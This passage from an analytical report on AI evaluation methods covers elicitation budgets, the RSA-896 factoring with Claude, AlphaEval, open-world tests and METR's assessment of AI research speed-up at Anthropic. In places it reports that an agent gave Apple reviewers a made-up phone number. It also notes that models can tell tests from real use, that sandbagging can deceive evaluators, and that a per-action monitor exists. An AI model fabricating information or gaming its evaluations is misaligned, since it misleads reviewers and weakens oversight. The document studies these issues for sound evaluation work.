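The same logs also showed a weakness that was not visible in the score. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores for consistency, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline that relied on the original scores would have underestimated how well both agents could handle ordinary requests and missed how easily customers could manipulate GPT-4 Turbo.

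### Ceilings for safety, floors for buyers

A score that is too low may cause a buyer to miss a useful system, but a score that is too high is worse, because the buyer may rely on a system that fails. For someone deciding whether a model is safe to release, a low score is the more serious error, since it may lead them to release a dangerous model, while a high score may delay a harmless one. Safety evaluators therefore need to know the best a system can do with good tools and plenty of money, whereas buyers need to know what performance they can depend on.

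In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out that measuring a system's average performance and showing what it can do require different tests. Measuring average performance takes a large sample, which limits how much a tester can spend on each task. A single expensive success can show that something is possible, but it reveals little about a typical attempt. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend reporting success rates for a given level of effort alongside the best result, where testers can afford it.

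Suppose an agent can break into a certain kind of server 5% of the time, at $20 a try. A company that wanted to use the agent to test its own servers would find a single run almost useless. But an attacker who made 50 independent tries would spend $1,000 and have a 92% chance of at least one success. Someone who took a benchmark score of 5% as a measure of danger would therefore underestimate the danger.

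But the attacker's advantage depends on being able to try again. If the first failed attempt sets off an alarm, the other 49 may never happen, so an attacker facing a well-defended target can be closer to a buyer who gets only one chance. A buyer who can easily check results, on the other hand, can also run the system many times and keep the best one.

A buyer and a safety evaluator should also score the same run differently. If a model refuses a cybersecurity task, the buyer should count that as a failure because the work didn't get done. The safety evaluator shouldn't, because someone might find a way around the refusal and the model might then succeed. Kirgis and colleagues similarly distinguish two problems with tight token limits. If a test is meant to measure a model's general ability, a limit that stops the agent early threatens the score's internal validity. If the test is meant to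 measure one system at one budget, the limit threatens external validity, because the score may not carry over to real use.

McFadyen and colleagues add that safety evaluators should look at small budgets as well as large ones. Results at high spending show what a well-funded group might do, and results at low spending show how many other people could do the same. A capability that costs $100,000 to elicit is a different kind of danger from one that costs $10, even if both models have the same maximum capability.

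For a buyer, the possibility of better elicitation doesn't by itself refute the aircraft comparison. Someone has to pay for the scaffold, the extra tokens and the checking, and the gains may still not outweigh the difficulties of real work. OpenAI presumably knows how to get good results from its own models, but those models still did worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original suite.

### Factoring RSA-896

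In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher combined a model with resources that no standard test supplies. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding two prime numbers from their product. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the two prime factors of RSA-896, a 270-digit (896-bit) challenge number, after finding them with Claude on 19 September. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that this was the second such record in 16 days.

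Claude adapted CADO-NFS, an existing factoring program, to run on GPUs, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026) reports that Claude also coordinated the calculation on up to 2,048 of Anthropic's GPUs, as a low-priority job that ran when they were otherwise idle. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) gives the total as ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is an average of about 1,100 GPUs running at once. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, renting them would have cost over $500,000, compared with the $5 and $10 limits in *CyberGym-E2E*.

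An earlier record, set in 2020, used the same program on ordinary processors. Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the calculation took roughly 2,700 core-years, using tens of thousands of machines over a few months. GPU-years and core-years are different units, so the two totals don't show how much more efficient the new calculation was.

Factoring is unusually well suited to this approach because anyone can check an answer perfectly, with almost no effort, by multiplying the two factors and comparing the result with the original number. Fowler and colleagues had to assume that such a check was available. Weis could also have tested the adapted program on smaller numbers before committing ten days of computing to it. Few business tasks are as easy to check, which is one reason to be careful about generalising from this success.

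A safety evaluator who had tested Claude with only a laptop's computing power might have concluded that it couldn't help anyone factor a number this large, but it could with a data centre's spare capacity. According to technews, Weis considers RSA-1024 keys vulnerable to many organisations with GPUs on that scale. Old devices that nobody has updated may still use such keys, so the upper limit of what Claude can do has practical consequences.

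The result doesn't threaten the 2048-bit keys in common use, because the method was not meaningfully faster than before and the difficulty rises steeply with key length. It also isn't evidence that Claude discovered new mathematics or could have obtained the GPUs by itself. One success doesn't show how often a similar project would work. Nobody has reported how long Weis would have needed to adapt the program without Claude, so we can't tell from the factors alone how much of the achievement was due to the model and how much to an expert with a data centre.

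## How far evaluators can reproduce deployment conditions

To predict performance in use, testers can include operating conditions in the test, as the Pentagon did when it specified bombs, fuel and tropical-day conditions for the F-35B's takeoff. Some operating conditions are easy to reproduce for an AI system, but others hardly exist until real people depend on it.

### What a test before release can include

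| Part of the load | Can a test include it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost limits | Yes | Testers can run the same tasks at several budgets. |
| Human graders | Yes, on small samples | Experts can apply their usual standards, but their time is expensive and they disagree. |
| Cluttered context | Mostly | Companies can supply real files and vague requests, but staff never write down some of what they know. |
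| Real tools and permissions | Mostly | An agent can do no harm in a copy of a company's systems, but the copy may look fake. |
| Long duration | Partly | An agent can work for days in a test, but a release can't wait for months of use. |
| Real users | Partly | Volunteers can try the system, but they have less at stake and less time to get used to it. |
| Adversaries | Partly | Hired attackers can look for weaknesses, but real ones are more numerous and keep trying after release. |
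| The surrounding organisation | Hardly | Each customer has its own reviewers and rules, and changes them in response to the system. |

Cost limits are easy to set, but testers have to decide whose limits to use. Udinmwen reports that researchers at OpenAI run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average Claude Code bill reached $856 per developer per month, or about $40 per working day. A test at one of these budgets is weak evidence about performance at the other.

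An agent can harmlessly delete files or send payments in a copy of a company's systems, but a careless copy can reveal that the work is a test. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents investigate 36 capability evaluations and 19 alignment evaluations, which test how a model tends to behave. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake. A fake-looking environment could also help a model tell a test from real work, although that is a different skill.

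Testers can avoid the problem by connecting the agent to live systems, where its mistakes can do real damage. They then need a way to stop harmful actions. In *Implementing and Evaluating a Basic Per-Action Monitor for Safer Evals*, Haskins, Saurous and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that can block individual actions, though they acknowledge gaps in the evidence that it works. A monitor that blocks legitimate actions would also make the agent look less capable than it is.

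Simulated users are inexpensive, but the simulated patients in the Oxford study reproduced only part of what went wrong with real people. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), used real people. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives a model further training) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

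This design avoids two problems that spoiled METR's second trial with developers. Nobody has to work without AI, and because everyone gets the same task, participants can't hold back the tasks that suit AI best. But the pilot covers only one task, with an easily measured result, and it doesn't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

Developers also pay red teams to attack their models before release. Kapoor and colleagues argue that outside evaluators often find problems that a company's own red team misses when it concentrates on known threats. Even good outside evaluators have only a few weeks, while attackers can work on a released model for as long as people use it and can share whatever succeeds.

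The surrounding organisation is the hardest part to reproduce because it reacts to the system. When the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied, the company handed much of the reviewing to AI. A test that reproduced the old review process would soon have been out of date.

### Tasks from companies' own requirements

Benchmark designers have worked more directly on cluttered context than on any other part of the load. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 94 tasks from the requirements of seven companies that use AI agents in their main business. They recruited each company, found out what it wanted from an agent, turned this into tasks that a computer could run and grade, and then checked and revised the tasks.

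Most benchmark designers start with finished work, such as a bug somebody has already fixed, so they know what a right answer looks like. The *AlphaEval* tasks keep the ambiguity of the companies' original requests. The information an agent needs may be scattered across PDFs, spreadsheets and images, and some requirements are unstated because a specialist would take them for granted.

The researchers tested six models in complete products instead of alone, using 14 combinations of the models with Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. This comes closer to a deployment configuration, meaning the model together with the tools, context, instructions, permissions and budget it has in use. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex.

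An 11-point difference between products is large enough to affect a purchase. It also contrasts with METR's finding that its own scaffold, Claude Code and Codex gave similar time horizons. The kind of work may partly explain this. METR's tasks have clear success criteria, while many of the companies wanted long professional documents, where how a product handles files and instructions may matter more.

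Lu, Xu and colleagues interpret the top score of 64.41 as evidence of a substantial gap between research and production, but the score alone doesn't establish this, because difficult tasks can also produce low scores. To measure the gap, they would need to test each task in two versions, one with the company's original request and scattered files and another with a clear specification and tidy inputs. The difference between the two scores would show how much the messier conditions lowered performance.

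Scores also varied by field, from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. The six fields average about 16 tasks each, so these scores are rough, but the 32-point gap is a good reason for a human resources department not to rely on the overall score.

*AlphaEval* still omits some deployment conditions. Its agents work in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no live customers. The researchers developed the marking criteria with experts, but programs and language models apply many of them, so the experts' standards count only as far as someone wrote them down in advance. The researchers also note that these standards change over time.

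### Long tasks in the real world

Evaluators can also leave the sandbox. Kapoor and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluations" for tests that give an agent a long, messy task, usually in a real setting, and rely on people reading closely what it did. They classify tests on five dimensions:

- whether the agent deals with live users, services or platforms
- whether the task would take a person days or weeks
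- whether there are few enough tasks to inspect each one closely
- whether people may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested
- whether evaluators mainly read the agent's logs or mainly compute a score.

A test does not have to meet all five. In one Anthropic experiment, agents wrote a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. The experiment took place in a sandbox, but it was long and the researchers studied it in detail. In another experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop with real customers, stock and money.

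For their own first test, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the app, sign it, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and get the app through review. It succeeded, but needed one avoidable human intervention because it forgot where certain credentials were.

The test cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app. The agent spent the other $975 on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. A coding benchmark would have covered only the development work. However, a programmer could reduce the cost of publishing an app this way by making the agent check less often. The agent itself changed its approach during the run to use fewer tokens, without anyone asking it to.

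The logs also showed that the agent had given Apple's reviewers a made-up phone number. An automated grader that checked only whether the app had appeared in the store would have missed this and recorded a success. A business might see the false number as a reason to supervise everything the agent submits.

An evaluation can combine a realistic setting with generous elicitation. In an open-world evaluation, people may solve a CAPTCHA for the agent, restart it after a technical failure or give it a large budget. Kapoor and colleagues intend this generosity because they want early warning of what agents may soon do widely. The App Store test included forms, deadlines and a real reviewer, but it was still a demonstration under favourable conditions. A customer with nobody to recover the missing credentials might not have got an app.

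These evaluations have also revealed weaknesses that a coding benchmark would miss. In the examples that Kapoor and colleagues survey, agents with good scaffolds stay on course through long coding projects, but the tasks they can manage by looking at a screen and clicking are ten to a hundred times shorter than those they can do in text.

### METR's longer and less tidy tasks

METR has made its large suite of tasks more demanding. In its November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people much longer than the old ones, as well as open-ended tasks that a program can't easily grade. The results depended heavily on the kind of task.

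| Kind of task | Result |
|---|---|
| Long tasks with checkable answers, mostly software | 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months |
| Coding and optimisation | Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested |
| Designing new AI evaluations | METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | Models did worse than people |

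The last two results come from Newsroom America, which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage. METR chose such tasks because automating AI research would require judgement, such as deciding what is worth measuring, as well as coding. For the evaluation-design task, METR could use its own researchers as expert graders.

A score of zero is hard to interpret without knowing how many human-designed evaluations the same staff would call useful. The maintainers who reviewed SWE-bench patches, for example, rejected about a third of the ones written by humans. A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how close the designs came to being useful. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. The philosophy task is easier to interpret because it includes a human comparison, although few employers need someone to score arguments.

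One explanation for the difference is that developers train models by reinforcement learning on problems with answers a program can check. This method is harder to use when success is vague or takes months to appear, as with the choice of a research direction. If that is right, a benchmark made only of checkable tasks tests models on the kind of work that training has improved most. Kapoor, commenting on the update, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models did worse on them.

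Longer tasks also make it more expensive to measure how long people take. If five people each spent 27 hours on one task at $100 an hour, METR would pay $13,500. A suite of a hundred such tasks would cost over a million dollars before any models were tested. Estimating the times would be cheaper, but the horizon would then depend on somebody's guess.

### Measuring AI at work inside Anthropic

An evaluator can study a system where it is already in use instead of adding load to a test. METR did this at Anthropic, whose staff use Claude to help develop the next versions of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic didn't pay METR but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

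The evaluators interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they also saw employee surveys but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR calls the access to internal data unprecedented and lists forecasts for a future model among the material.

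METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

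Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations, according to Bot Mutiny, are that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The interval around 1.9 understates the real uncertainty because it depends on one analysis being right.

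METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, AI alone would have made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast.

This measurement includes some deployment conditions that no test before release could. If Claude's code had waited months for review, or if correcting it had taken all the time researchers saved, the next models would not have arrived sooner. The measurement therefore comes closer to capturing usable capability than counting lines of code or pull requests does.

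But METR measured the results of Anthropic's research mainly with benchmarks. If newer models have improved more on benchmarks than at real work, Anthropic's useful progress has accelerated by less than the index suggests. Lorica raises a similar caveat about how far the finding applies to complex work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, but omits the qualification about well-specified tasks.

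OpenAI has published measurements of its own agents at work, and the results vary widely by task. According to Udinmwen, the agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). The ratios Naam calculated imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for internal work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Such short horizons can be consistent with a large speed-up in research. OpenAI and Google measured how often an agent finishes a job, while METR estimated how fast a whole company progresses when people direct the agents. An agent that usually needs help can still save its user hours, as participants in METR's pilot found. Anthropic's models and working methods may also differ from those of its competitors.

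### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's account. METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers advance faster. METR could still share its broadest conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and identify findings that depended on that material. It published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

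Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted the missing evidence well. This is a serious limitation because, by METR's account, much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. Repeating the analysis with only public models could also lead to a different conclusion. Mowshowitz argues that a single jump with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, could explain the results from those models, but that the unreleased models make this explanation untenable.

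The access still allowed METR to check a public claim that nobody else could. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

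The difference between slightly below and slightly above two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She concluded from the public version that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold.

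In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and points out that OpenAI has published far more detail. Anthropic's reason deserves some weight, since describing what speeds up AI research could help competitors speed up theirs. But Anthropic also has an interest in how close it appears to be to its own threshold. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without publishing the secrets. Evidence in military operational testing can also be secret, but the testers work for the buyer.

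### What the EU Code of Practice requires

A regulator can require developers to test under realistic conditions. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and its voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models, those the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, and covers dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

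Companies that sign the Code commit to minimising under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by sandbagging. The Code suggests adjusting the computing power a model can use while it works, improving its scaffold and tools, refining prompts and giving the model further training. It then sets two minimum standards:

1. The evaluators' elicitation must match what the relevant malicious users could achieve.
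2. The test must match the context in which the company expects people to use the model, for example with an equivalent scaffold or equivalent tools.

To work out the expected context, the company must take into account products that it plans or is considering for the model. It must also take into account known uses of similar models, unless it can rule out similar use of its own model. A company that intends to sell a model inside a coding agent therefore can't meet the standard by testing only the bare model.

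The first standard calls for a ceiling and the second for a likely configuration, so the Code allows that these may be different tests. It is much less specific about other deployment conditions. The examples of context are scaffolds and tools, and the standard gives no guidance on how a company should represent hurried users, overworked reviewers or a customer's spending limit. Because the chapter concerns systemic risk, a company could follow it fully and still give a hospital or a bank little evidence of how well the model would do their work.

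The Code also calls for rigorous evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These aims can conflict, and evaluators decide under the Code how to balance them. Evaluators can repeat a test in a sealed environment exactly. A trial with live users may better reflect real use, but it may be impossible to repeat exactly.

### What realism costs

Realistic evaluations are expensive to repeat enough times for a precise result. Estimating a success rate to within 10 percentage points can take about 96 independent runs. Those runs would cost $96,000 at the App Store test's price of $1,000 each, and nearly $2 million at the roughly $20,000 that Anthropic spent on its C compiler experiment.

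Comparing agents is even harder. A tester would need about 350 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% and a 70% success rate. At the lower price, those runs would cost $700,000. Open-world evaluators usually make only a few runs, so chance variation between runs can be larger than the difference between the agents.

Repeating the test later doesn't solve this, because the world has changed. Apple may revise its forms, and an agent with internet access may find an account of how an earlier agent got its app approved. If a newer model then does better, the evaluator can't easily tell whether the model has improved or the task has become easier. Even two teams that set the same task in the same month may not get comparable results if one helps its agent more often.

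Cheap, fixed benchmarks are still the better tool for ranking models, provided the ranking also holds for the work in question. A company choosing an agent could use one to reduce a dozen candidates to two, then give both a few weeks of its own work. Its usual reviewers would mark the results without knowing which agent produced them. The company would learn more about the agent it was going to buy than a benchmark designer would, though less about agents in general.

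The results of such a trial also go out of date. The developer may replace the model, the customer may connect it to new tools, and staff may learn to write better requests or stop checking the answers. The EU Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to update their risk assessments when a model gains tools or computing power, or when people start using it in materially different ways.

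Most customers have no such requirement and would have to repeat their own tests after each change. Many companies that build AI products are poorly equipped to do this. When Lu, Xu and colleagues surveyed 27 of them, 19 had developers do the testing as a side task and seven had no explicit criteria for judging their agents. Seventeen had little confidence that updating the model improved their product.
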